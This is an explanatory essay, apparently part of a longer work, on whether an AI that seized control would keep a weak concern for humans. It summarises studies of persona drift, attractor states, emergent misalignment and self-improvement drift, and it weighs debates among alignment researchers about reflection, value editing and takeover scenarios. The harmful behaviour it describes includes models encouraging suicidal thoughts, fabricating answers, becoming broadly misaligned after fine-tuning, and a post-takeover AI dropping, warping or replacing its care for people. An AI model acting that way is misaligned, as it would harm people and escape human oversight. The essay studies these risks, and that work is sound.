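Developers train language models to play a character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) stay in that character. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared this with its activity when it answered as itself. The difference gave them a scale of how assistant-like a model's activity is.

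They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI playing the user. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three well away from it. Harmful answers were more common farther from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues kept the models' internal activity within its usual range, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them, with no loss of ability on their tests. The researchers concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character.

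The models' position on the scale depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on their previous position. So the drift came from what the user said rather than from gradual erosion over time, and a user who asks for a checklist brings the assistant back. This raises the question of what happens when the model is talking to another AI instead.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The conversations started out alike, then moved towards an end state characteristic of each model, whatever the topic. To check that these end states were distinct, Ko and Geiping divided the distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread among its own endpoints. The ratio was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08. When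 they paired different models, some pulled their partners towards their own habits. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

The best-known example of such an end state is what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss" when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of that model's conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's tendencies, so small biases grew at every turn. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* in Nautilus reports that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the bliss began.

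Later Claude models settle on different topics when they talk with copies of themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%), performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about half). Topics of conversation are not values, but if something similar happens to values, an AI that talked only with its own copies would tend to exaggerate whatever tendencies it already had. That could strengthen a weak concern for humans, or a competing tendency that outweighs it.

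### Narrow training with broad effects

Drift from training is more worrying than drift within a conversation, because the model starts each new conversation unchanged but keeps the effects of training. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that is *fine-tuned* (trained further on a small set of examples) to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues showed this with insecure computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers on a general test from 0% to 40.7%.

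The effect occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad consequences. One result suggests that the training brings out a character the model could already play. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked one small part of a model's internal activity throughout the fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of responses to 0%, while blocking a random part of the same size left it at 27.5%. The damage also varies by question, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how badly a model would do on particular questions from its internal activity before the fine-tuning.

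Anthropic has the same worry about much milder training. It suggests in its constitution that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when that doesn't help the person, might conclude that it is the sort of entity that puts avoiding blame first.

The earlier calculation about upgrades assumed some probability p that an improvement would accidentally wipe out the concern for humans. These experiments give reason to doubt that p is tiny, at least for systems built as they are now, because training a model on other matters seems able to make it less decent towards people. However, the training data in the experiments was itself harmful, and an AI that trained itself on harmless engineering problems might see no such effect. Researchers found the damage because they looked for it. An AI could look too, but how hard it looked would depend on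 w.

### Drift over cycles of self-improvement

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift while a system repeatedly improves its own work, which is closer to the situation after a takeover. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks divided equally between coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each cycle, the model answered, the researchers' system evaluated the answer, and the model tried again with that feedback in a new prompt, for up to 20 cycles. "Self-improvement" here means revising answers with feedback.

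Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the model's first one:

GDI = 0.38S + 0.29D + 0.21F + 0.12V

S is the change in meaning, D the change in the overall distribution of answers, F the change in format and V the change in vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the four coefficients to a small set of answers that human experts had labelled as drifting or not, and set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

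Average drift stayed below the threshold, at 0.320 for coding, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. It rose in the early cycles and levelled off after three to five cycles. Quality improved by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The model broke none of the researchers' rules for coding and mathematics. It broke rules 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of those violations were fabrications.

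The index is an obviously weak measure of values because it tracks how different an answer is from the first one, so correcting a mistake can raise it as much as making one. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Most importantly, Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same cycles without their safeguards, so they could not confirm their expectation that drift would then be much worse. The pattern of rule-breaking is more useful evidence. The models always followed rules that software can check, such as whether code is valid, but sometimes broke rules that take judgement, and "care about humans" is much more like the second kind.

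Sahoo and colleagues also give a simple model of when drift stays bounded. Let D now stand for total drift, μ for the average improvement per cycle, and L for a constant. They assume that drift in the next cycle is about L(D + μ). If L is below 1, some of the old drift disappears each cycle, and the total settles at Lμ/(1 − L). With L at 0.8 and μ at 0.05, it settles at 0.2. With L at 1, none of the old drift disappears, so the total grows by 0.05 every cycle and reaches 1 after twenty. They note that a system with L at 1 or more needs outside correction to remain stable.

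An unanchored value is like the system with L at 1. Small losses add up when nobody reverses them. Suppose each redesign reduces the AI's concern for humans by 1% and nothing restores it. A weight of one in a million would fall to one in a billion, roughly the weight needed to spare people at takeover, after about 690 redesigns. After about 3,200, or about 62 years of weekly redesigns, it would fall below the much smaller weight needed to leave humanity one star in the long run. The 1% is invented, and real changes might go in both directions, in which case the concern could grow.

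### Systems without power

None of the systems in these experiments held power over anyone. Researchers set their goals, chose the pressures on them, and could stop the run at any time. A model giving in to emails from imaginary stakeholders is weak evidence about how an AI with no stakeholders would behave. Partial concern for humans would also be a goal acquired in training, and Arike and colleagues tested only goals supplied in a prompt. They left open whether goals acquired in training drift in the same way.

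Few of these systems could examine or edit themselves, either. Everitt's realistic agent is an exception, since it chooses every change to itself. The trading agents had no such choice, and the fine-tuned models had no control over their training. Qwen3-8B could revise its answers but not the values behind them. An AI that could inspect itself might notice that its concern for humans had weakened and restore it. Or, on examining that concern closely for the first time, the AI might decide it was better off without it.

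## Whether reflection would remove a weak concern

People tend to question their values when two of them conflict, for example when loyalty to a friend requires a lie. An AI built with current methods would probably face many such conflicts, because nobody designs its drives to fit together. Before a takeover, its developers might notice how it was resolving these conflicts and object. Afterwards it would resolve them alone, and its concern for humans would be one small drive among many.

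### What counts as a flaw

The formal results on goal preservation cover an agent that already has one utility function, in which each value has a fixed weight. An agent in conflict with itself is still working out how much each drive should count, so it may get several answers when it judges a change by its present values.

Suppose an AI is considering what to do with its concern for humans. It could keep the concern, drop it, or widen it to cover every mind that might ever exist. Three equally strong drives bear on the choice, and the AI goes with whatever two of the three favour:

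| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of changing itself | Keep | Drop | Widen |
| Dislike of arbitrary exceptions | Drop | Widen | Keep |
| Kindness | Widen | Keep | Drop |

Two drives favour keeping the concern over dropping it, two favour dropping it over widening it, and two favour widening it over keeping it. No option beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order in which the AI compares them. The option left out of the first comparison wins. For example, if the AI first compares keeping with dropping, keeping wins but then loses to widening. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

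This example is favorable to humans, because it gives kindness as much weight as the other drives. A drive with a weight of one in a million would decide the outcome only if the others almost exactly balanced. Whether a weak concern survives therefore depends mostly on values that may have nothing to do with humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that repairs its own flaws will repair whatever it currently regards as flaws. When people are torn between spite and reconciliation, the wiser ones arguably tend to choose reconciliation, but that is because of the motives humans happen to have. Even among humans there are exceptions, since a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just become more dangerous. An AI's conflicts might be between much stranger drives, such as whatever leads a chatbot to inflame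 a user's psychosis and whatever leads it to make up facts, and it would settle them using other strange drives.

This is why they claim that any scraps of humane goals might be "undone in an afternoon". They add that an AI's meta-preferences are no more likely to be kind than its direct preferences. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either.

That is a good argument against hoping that reflection would make an indifferent AI kind, but a weaker argument that reflection would remove a concern the AI already has. If the AI's meta-preferences are no likelier to be kind than its preferences, it may have no extra reason to keep the concern, but that doesn't give it a reason to drop it. General preferences for simplicity, consistency or efficiency could easily give it one, since each counts against a small exception for one species without being about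 humans. A preference that favoured the exception would usually have to be more specific. This asymmetry is probably the best support for their pessimism.

On the other hand, human writing contains a lot of kindness and a lot of approval of kindness. A model that learned from it could acquire both a preference for being kind and a preference for having that preference. An AI with a little kindness would then be more likely than other AIs to approve of having it. Nobody knows how much of this would carry over to a system far more intelligent than the people who wrote the text.

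The AI would also have to decide which of its drives are goals and which are only habits that used to serve a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with something like human curiosity that decides to replace it with an efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth. If its curiosity was only a means of learning useful things, the AI loses nothing it wanted. Soares similarly argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that there are many ways to get the benefits niceness gave our ancestors without being nice. If an AI became concerned about people because this helped it please them during training, it might come to see the concern as only a means of pleasing them, which it no longer needs to do after the takeover.

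Knowing where a drive came from doesn't settle whether to keep it, though. People know they like sugar because it led their ancestors to calories. Some treat the liking as a weakness to overcome, and others think life without cake would be worse.

Some of the AI's other drives might be about humans too. One participant in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of other human-like preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over others. This participant thought that, from a selfish point of view, it might be better if the AI simply killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, though he thought that training pushes AIs towards spite far less than evolution pushed humans. If an AI had both kinds of drive, its large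 projects would barely affect which one it acted on, because acting on either would take very few resources. Reflection could then protect or harm people, depending on whether it removed the hostile drive or the kind one.

### Caring about whoever happens to exist

In 2023, Habryka objected to Christiano, describing one way reflection could remove the concern. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a 2024 LessWrong post written to restart the debate, reprints the exchange.

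Christiano had defined kindness as caring about whatever weak agents actually exist. Habryka doubted that such kindness would survive once an agent reflected on it and removed its *status quo bias*, the tendency to favour things because they are already there. Far more minds could exist than do exist, and the agent might find no good reason to treat the existing ones specially. It might instead care about whichever possible minds seemed most worth creating. Habryka thought he would more likely than not reach this view himself, and give no special consideration to beings that merely happened to be alive in 2022.

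If he is right, an AI could lose its concern for living people without becoming selfish. It would be acting on its kindness as it had come to understand it. But his evidence was a prediction of what he would think after reflecting, which he had not yet done.

Christiano replied that if long reflection reliably turned agents against existing beings, humans who thought for long enough would also want to replace existing creatures with something better. He did not believe that humans would collectively eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing agents if they had time to reflect, and he expected most people to be sceptical too. Treating existing and possible beings alike is typical of *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, but Christiano thought it very rare elsewhere.

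A weak concern for humans could lose 99% of its weight and still be enough for an AI to spare them. A weight of one in a million would fall to one in a hundred million. Greenblatt roughly estimates that sparing people would take a billionth of the AI's resources, so the remaining weight would still be ten times what is needed. Habryka's argument therefore works only if reflection removes nearly all of the special regard for humans. The kind of reflection he described might well do that, because an agent that decides a distinction is arbitrary is more likely to stop making it than to make it 99% less. But an agent that was only 90% convinced might hedge and keep a tenth of its concern, which would be enough to spare people.

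Habryka replied that Christiano had misunderstood him. He expected ideas of kindness to diverge chaotically, in thousands or maybe millions of possible ways, depending on an agent's starting assumptions, culture and circumstances. He was not predicting that agents would agree on replacing everyone. He would not be surprised to disagree with other humans about the result, and he took his uncertainty about where he would end up as evidence for this.

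This version is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If reflection could go in thousands of directions, nobody should count on an AI's concern surviving it. But to be nearly certain that people would die, one must also believe that almost all of those directions are fatal. Habryka expected most of them to fail to give present-day humans what they genuinely want, but people can stay alive without getting everything they want. In a parallel argument with Soares, Christiano said that an agent could avoid killing people without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. It could respect their autonomy, or notice that they strongly dislike its plan and try something else.

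Greenblatt, who joined the exchange later, found it implausible that most humans would decide on reflection to let humanity die out and use the resources for something else. He could imagine wanting to end existing copies of himself to free up resources, but partly because he would already accept this now. He expected he would still want to keep people alive if they preferred to live.

Greenblatt's distinction suggests an answer to the charge that regard for existing beings is arbitrary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops it in *Being nicer than Clippy*, where he argues that a key part of niceness is responding directly to the preferences of the agents one deals with. If some aliens don't want to be killed, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, existing beings differ in a way that matters from those who never exist, because they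 have preferences that an agent can override. Another participant told Habryka much the same thing, that the kindness in question is for things because they already exist, and that filling part of the universe with new beings to be kind to is something else.

This is a good reply for an agent whose concern takes that form. But an AI that cared about total happiness would have no reason to prefer living people to happier replacements, and nobody knows which form an AI's concern would take.

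Another objection was that Habryka's argument that kindness would break down assumed an agent that pushes each of its values as far as it will go. A nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible, and an AI that has learned to respect weak agents need not look for ways to maximise that respect. Such strong optimisation is a reasonable assumption about a superintelligent AI's main projects, but the AI might not pursue every minor value in the same way.

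### Steering one's own reflection

Ngo replied to Habryka that an AI with any kindness would avoid changes whose results would horrify it. The argument for goal preservation covers the changes an agent makes to itself, and Ngo's reply extends it to the thinking that leads to those changes.

Habryka answered that reflection need not horrify whoever is doing it. He expected to be horrified by the AI's reflection, though not by his own, because the AI would start with different moral assumptions, different circumstances and different ways of trading off its values. He had seen this happen between people. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, deeply endorse *hedonic utilitarianism*, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. Habryka finds the reflection that led them there horrifying, but they didn't, or they wouldn't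 have gone through with it.

These two claims are compatible because Ngo's is about how good the result is by the AI's starting values, and Habryka's is about how good it is by someone else's. If the AI starts out concerned for living people in roughly the way they would wish, guiding its reflection by its own standards protects them. If its concern already differs a little from what they would wish, it can follow its standards perfectly and still reach a result that is terrible for them.

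Ngo's argument also relies on the AI foreseeing where its reflection will lead. Soares pointed out that creatures with preferences as inconsistent as humans' can endorse every step in a chain of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares give drug addiction as an example of self-modification that reinforces itself, where someone takes a step through foolishness, error or choice and is then never willing or able to turn back. A superintelligent AI would see much further ahead than an addict, but it couldn't always know the conclusion of a long line of thought without doing the thinking, and by then it might already have accepted the conclusion.

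How strongly an AI steers its own reflection also depends on how much it cares, as with risky upgrades. An AI that gives humans a weight of one in a million would not be horrified to lose that concern, and it would not pass up a line of thought that it expected to improve its main projects even slightly.

### Where people would end up

Christiano's reply to Habryka relied on how humans would behave if they reflected, but Carlsmith questions whether humans would agree. In another essay from the same series as *Being nicer than Clippy*, he starts from Yudkowsky's fear that an agent with slightly wrong values would produce a terrible world if it pursued them with enough power, and asks what follows if this is also true of other people. One hope is that most humans would, after enough reflection, converge on values so similar that it wouldn't matter much whose values shaped the future. Carlsmith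 calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Most people care partly about themselves, their families and their communities, and this might not fade as they thought harder.

Someone who gave up that hope would have reason to distrust other people's reflection, and eventually their own, and would trust only their current values. Carlsmith explores this position more than he endorses it. This extreme form of goal preservation shows how little the principle has in common with an open-minded search for better values.

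Carlsmith has also questioned whether reflection has a single endpoint even for one person. Many philosophers hold that a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of them would value, given full information and unlimited time to think. But there are many ways to idealise a person. The idealised version might think alone or argue with others, hear the arguments in one order or another, and alter its emotions or leave them as they are. Different choices could lead to different values. If nothing beyond the person's present attitudes identifies the correct version, at some point they simply have to choose.

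An AI would also have to choose a way of reflecting, and it would choose using the drives it already has. In the earlier example, the AI ended up with different values depending on which options it compared first, and after a takeover nobody else would set that order. An AI that liked quick, tidy answers might choose a way of reflecting that treats small exceptions as errors. One that had learned caution from human writing might keep each of its values unless it found a strong case against it. Unless people know which way of reflecting the AI would choose, they cannot predict whether a weak concern would survive, and that uncertainty counts against both confident pessimism and confident hope.

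Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, uses the term *alignment stability problem* for the question of whether an AI that starts out with acceptable values would keep them as it learns and changes. Values are *reflectively stable* if an agent would keep them after examining them with full power to change them. Herd thinks an agent's most important goal will be reflectively stable, because having a goal practically includes wanting not to change it before achieving it. He is much less sure which values a mind with many interacting goals would settle on. People die before their values settle, but those of an AI whose preferences are stored in a neural network might settle fairly quickly, and the result would probably depend on how the AI decides to revise its beliefs and goals. Herd doesn't claim to have an answer, and thinks researchers have paid little attention to the problem.

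His argument is strongest for an AI's most important goal. Partial concern for humans is by definition not that goal, so the argument gives the least reassurance about the concern people would depend on. If an AI's values do settle quickly, though, the danger from reflection comes mostly at the beginning. A concern that remained once they had settled would probably not be lost to reflection later.

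### Priorities too small to think about

Reflection takes effort, so an AI might never examine a concern that makes up a millionth of what it wants. Greenblatt counts this neglect as a danger, since an AI with a faint wish to save people might never act on it. Neglect could also preserve the wish, because the AI would not decide to remove a value it had never examined. One commenter in the 2024 discussion mentioned "small vestigial values" that might remain because nothing had selected against them and nobody had intentionally removed them.

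Whether neglect helps or harms people probably depends on when it happens. During the takeover and the rapid industrial growth that follows, people survive only if the AI accommodates them, for example by not boiling the oceans and by accepting a short delay. Neglect at that stage, when the AI is busiest, could kill everyone. Another commenter argued that kindness would also take the largest share of the AI's computing power at the beginning, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. If the AI had already set the Earth aside for people, they would need much less from it, and neglect would mostly mean that it never reconsidered the arrangement.

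The same commenter claimed that working out how much sunlight to leave for humans would probably use more computation than the sunlight was worth. That is hard to believe, since an AI running a whole solar system could settle the question once. The commenter's better argument was that having to take humans into account would rule out some of the simplifications that make calculations much easier, such as treating small quantities as zero or exploiting symmetries. This would affect everything from long-range planning to the design of hardware and software.

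This loss is part of k in the earlier calculation, the share of its other aims that the AI gives up by keeping the concern. It also gives the AI a reason to notice the concern. An AI might overlook a value that had no effect on its work, but it would probably investigate one that kept complicating its plans. It could then confine the concern to plans that affect the Earth, or decide that removing it was simpler.

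### What could help a weak value survive

The earlier condition for keeping the concern was w > (1 − w)(c + k) + m, where c is the share of its other aims that the AI gives up by sparing people and m is how much it would like to be rid of the concern. That condition left out any help from the AI's other values. Let s be how much those values would lose if the concern disappeared. The AI then keeps the concern when

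w + s > (1 − w)(c + k) + m.

In the earlier example, w was one millionth, and a taste for tidiness worth two millionths was enough to remove the concern. With k at zero, an s of just over one millionth would preserve the concern. That support is tiny, but it would double the AI's motivation to keep the concern.

Other values might support the concern, such as honesty, if the AI had told people that it would look after them, or a sense of fairness. Christiano remarked that it's hard to distinguish human kindness from the thought that the positions could have been reversed, and that one would then have wanted the other side to be kind. An AI that reasoned like this would have a reason to spare people apart from its concern for them, and a reason to restore that concern if it faded. But a supporting value protects people only if it requires them to be alive. An AI that was interested in humans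 only as a source of information might be satisfied with detailed records of them.

If the AI wants to be the sort of agent that cares about humans, m is negative, because the AI would regard losing the concern as a loss. With k at 10⁻⁵, a concern with a weight of one in a million is ten times too weak to meet the condition on its own. But if the AI's approval of the concern is worth 2 × 10⁻⁵, so that m is −2 × 10⁻⁵, the right side of the condition falls below zero and the AI keeps the concern. A weak preference can therefore survive if the AI has a stronger preference for having it.

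The AI would have to approve of its concern for humans early enough to protect it. In a related debate about whether values are fragile, one participant said that an AI that endorsed its own altruism would avoid settling its conflicts in ways it could foresee would corrupt or remove that altruism. The participant saw more danger in the period when an AI has acquired a value but doesn't yet endorse it, and thought it would probably be difficult to connect the value to the AI's reflection well enough to make it permanent. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had listed the same difficulty as an open question in his proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, a simple test case. He did not know how to keep the AI's other learned values from removing the one for diamonds. In Turner's proposal, the developers choose the value and try to make it last, but nobody would have tried to preserve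 a faint concern for humans that an AI had picked up by accident.

An AI might also protect the concern by making a binding decision before it reflects, perhaps by handing control of the Earth to a simple program that its later self could not easily alter. Greenblatt expects that many humans or aliens would make trades or *precommitments*, decisions meant to bind their later selves, before they had thought everything through, though he considers this probably ill-advised. Preferences that would not survive reflection could therefore still have a large influence on the future.

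A simple arrangement would probably be easier to protect than a complicated one. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2023 exchange, suggested that a first approximation to pseudokindness is strict non-intervention. The AI would draw a boundary around people and their surroundings, allot them some computing power, and leave them alone indefinitely. This wouldn't protect people from each other, as Nesov acknowledged, but the AI would have to make few judgements about what is good for them, so it would have less to revise on later reflection.

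An AI would give up only a limited amount for such protection. If it gives humans a weight of one in a million and thinks there is a 50% chance that reflection will remove its concern, it would sacrifice at most about half a millionth of its other aims to bind itself. That is hundreds of times the billionth it gives up by sparing people, so it could still choose to bind itself if doing so didn't interfere much with its main projects.

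The AI would also have to want to lock in its weak concern for humans, which depends on how much it trusts its later judgement. If it expected its later self to understand more and judge better, it would see a later decision to drop the concern as correcting a mistake, and would have no reason to prevent it. It would protect the concern from its own further thinking only if it trusted its present values more than the ones it expected to reach. It is therefore hard to hope both that an AI would become kinder through reflection and that it would lock in a weak kindness beforehand, because these require opposite attitudes to its later self.

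## How the meaning of caring about humans could change

People could do badly under an AI even if it kept its concern for humans at full strength. The earlier calculations set H at 1 if the AI looked after humans and 0 if it did not, and took the meaning of "looking after" for granted. After a takeover, the AI also decides what looking after humans means. If it comes to count something else as looking after them, the concern keeps its weight w and still influences what the AI does, but people may get nothing they would call kindness. Goal preservation does not help much, because the AI may see the new meaning as a clearer version of the old one, and nobody outside it could make it reconsider.

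### From a vague wish to a precise one

Soares made this case in 2023, in the comments on his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. The post argues that goodwill towards all kinds of minds is itself a human value, which an AI will lack unless somebody works out how to instill it. Christiano's defence of small amounts of kindness began as a reply to the post.

Soares conceded to Christiano that there was a decent chance people now alive would have an enjoyable future if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he thought pseudokindness was underdefined, and expected many ways of defining it to go badly. For example, if the AI satisfied people's preferences by granting their wishes, perhaps only the most careful and conscientious people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive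 and well. A baby probably doesn't want to grow up, so the AI would also have to decide whether satisfying the baby's preferences includes letting it age.

Soares accepted that a superintelligent AI could work out how humans would answer such questions, but he doubted that it would care about those answers in particular, when so many others also fit the words.

According to a participant in the 2024 discussion, "what a human wants" might mean the person's current urges, the goals they would state if asked, what they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, or what they would want after years of reflection. Where that reflection led would depend on how they went about it. A smoker can have an urge for a cigarette and still state a goal of quitting. In the participant's most extreme example, an AI interprets human wants as momentary states of mind and fills space with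 copies of people frozen in an instant of bliss.

Soares guessed that most versions of pseudokindness would leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he would go above 90%. Another reader replied that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out as a species, is so simple and deep that nearly any measure of what people want would pick it up. This seems a good objection to Soares's guess, but it is less reassuring about versions that keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

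### Edits and better uses

Even if the AI settles on a reasonable meaning of caring about humans, its other values can still affect what it does with them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* with how people treat other species. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog get little attention until they die out. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm fly larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and with good enough technology, most people would probably alter the flies or at least have them supply an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent, and make a new breed of people without loneliness or without music.

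The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people want to alter screwworm flies to protect the animals the flies eat, and human loneliness doesn't harm other animals in that way. But people eat other animals too, so an AI that was kind to weak creatures in general might want to alter humans to protect animals such as chickens.

A small extension of the earlier calculation shows why a weak concern is so easy to edit. Say that leaving people as they are satisfies the AI's concern completely, while changing them in some way satisfies it to a degree q and is worth e to the AI's other values. The AI makes the change when wq + e > w, or

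e > w(1 − q).

With w at one millionth and q at 0.9, the change needs to be worth only a little more than one ten-millionth to the AI's other values. If w were a tenth, it would have to be worth more than a hundredth. So a concern a thousand times stronger than needed to keep people alive may still have almost no influence on what they become.

However, most of the AI's other values would give it almost no reason to change people. An AI that wants to fill galaxies with machinery, for example, gains next to nothing by changing the people on one planet. Its reasons to change them would come from its other values about people, or about minds like theirs, and an AI trained on human conversation could well have several such values.

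The AI might also find something better to do with the same resources. Soares said, for example, that he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to develop into higher beings and learn "the meaning of friendship". He also guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it to mature alone. He concluded that humans, though they might be kind, are probably not pseudokind even at the level of one part in a million. That weakens Christiano's argument, which uses humans as the one observed case of a pseudokind mind.

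Habryka similarly expected that an AI that cared about anything like humans would take some idealised human as its standard and prefer that to actual humans. For a language model, he speculated, the ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. In the calculation above, q would then be greater than 1, because the replacement would satisfy the AI's concern better than people do, and the AI would need no other motive to replace them. One reader was less worried, and bet that even such heavily optimised humans would be people in the ways that mattered to him. That may reassure someone who cares about the future in general, but the existing people would still be replaced.

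### Consulting the people concerned

Christiano thought Soares misunderstood ordinary kindness. He took Soares to mean that humans might be nice to fish in some sense, but that the fish would find the result as objectionable as murder. Christiano answered that normal people would drop a plan that the fish really disliked and look for another way to help.

Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as consistent as human ones. Its members argue about what the humans will do when they arrive. One expects the humans to leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources, because killing them has no real benefit and humans seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live, and will force a change on them as bad as murder. Christiano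 found the first prediction far more plausible. He called it really misleading to claim that avoiding murder requires exactly the right form of caring, and that this form is very rare.

A third participant added that a person who feared getting it wrong could leave the aliens alone. This participant also thought that caring about someone's preferences could include caring about how that person would want to revise them.

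The main evidence for Christiano's view is how people treat each other, since animals cannot say what they think of a plan and nobody has seen how humans would treat a weaker species that could. Kindness to animals is compatible with some grim outcomes. For example, one reader of the exchange loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, yet would not mind a future without chickens.

Soares answered that consultation doesn't solve the whole problem, because creatures led astray by a series of small changes may never strongly dislike any of them. Humans who gain power before they are wise might ruin themselves this way. He pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

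By the end, though, he said the conversation was shifting him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought that Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. This concession is about survival and doesn't change his claim about the right kind of caring.

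Soares thought the remaining disagreement was about how natural human-style caring is. He could see an AI coming to "grant all their wishes within a budget", but was much more sceptical that one would "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way". Christiano's rule of stopping when people object seems to lie between the two. To follow it, an AI must recognise a refusal and give it weight, but it does not need a theory of what is good for people. Developers train today's assistants to do roughly this with their users, which is some reason to hope that the habit would be part of any concern the assistants acquired. But developers also train assistants to grant requests, which is the version of caring that worried Soares.

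### A low weight on the wrong thing

In the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI some humanlike values differs from giving it all human values at a low weight. This distinction bears on all the calculations with w. An AI with all human values at a low weight would be good for people, because it would spend most of its resources on its own projects but a millionth of them as people would have wished. An AI with only some humanlike values would spend that millionth on its own incomplete version of what people value.

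In the calculation, the utility function contains some other quantity, H′, in place of H. The weight determines how much the AI will give up for H′, but raising it does not make H′ more like H. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would produce a future in which the same best day repeats forever, and a higher weight would only produce more of it. They don't expect this particular outcome, since engineers who could get that close to human values would almost surely not release the AI before finishing.

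Versions of H′ that are more realistic for an AI can be much worse. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* suggests that an AI could care deeply about its creators and still freeze them in amber or keep them alive against their will. It might also stop them from reproducing, make the last generation modestly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. In that case, the AI could spare everyone now alive and meet the condition w > c, but humanity would still die out.

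The distinction also limits what anyone can learn from an AI's good behaviour. Many different motives produce the same conduct while an AI has few options, so one that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Testing it before a takeover might show that it has something like a concern for humans, but not whether that concern is H or H′.

The novelty example assumes that the AI designs the future in detail. If it left people to run their own lives, they would supply the novelty themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an AI would not need a full list of human values if its goal pointed at humans and at whatever humans are trying to do. They think giving an AI such a goal is a hard problem that humanity could one day solve, but not with present training methods, partly because the AI would still need the right notions of "humanity" and of "what they are trying to do". So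 their dispute with Christiano is largely about whether an AI can learn to defer to people without first learning most of what people value.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Both of those notions belong to a human picture of the world. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains, and an agent that learns enough may replace the model in which its goals made sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it unclear which states of the world the agent should prefer. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

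His solution was to translate the old goal into the new model. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which old state it corresponds to, or the probability that it corresponds to each of several. The new state then gets the old state's value, or the average of the possible old states' values, weighted by their probabilities.

Many translations between the old and new models are possible, so De Blanc had the agent look for a pair, one in each direction, that would let it use either model in place of the other. To test a pair, the agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with the new model's prediction. It repeats this test in the other direction and also compares the two models' predictions of what it would observe. The best pair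 is the one with the smallest total mismatch.

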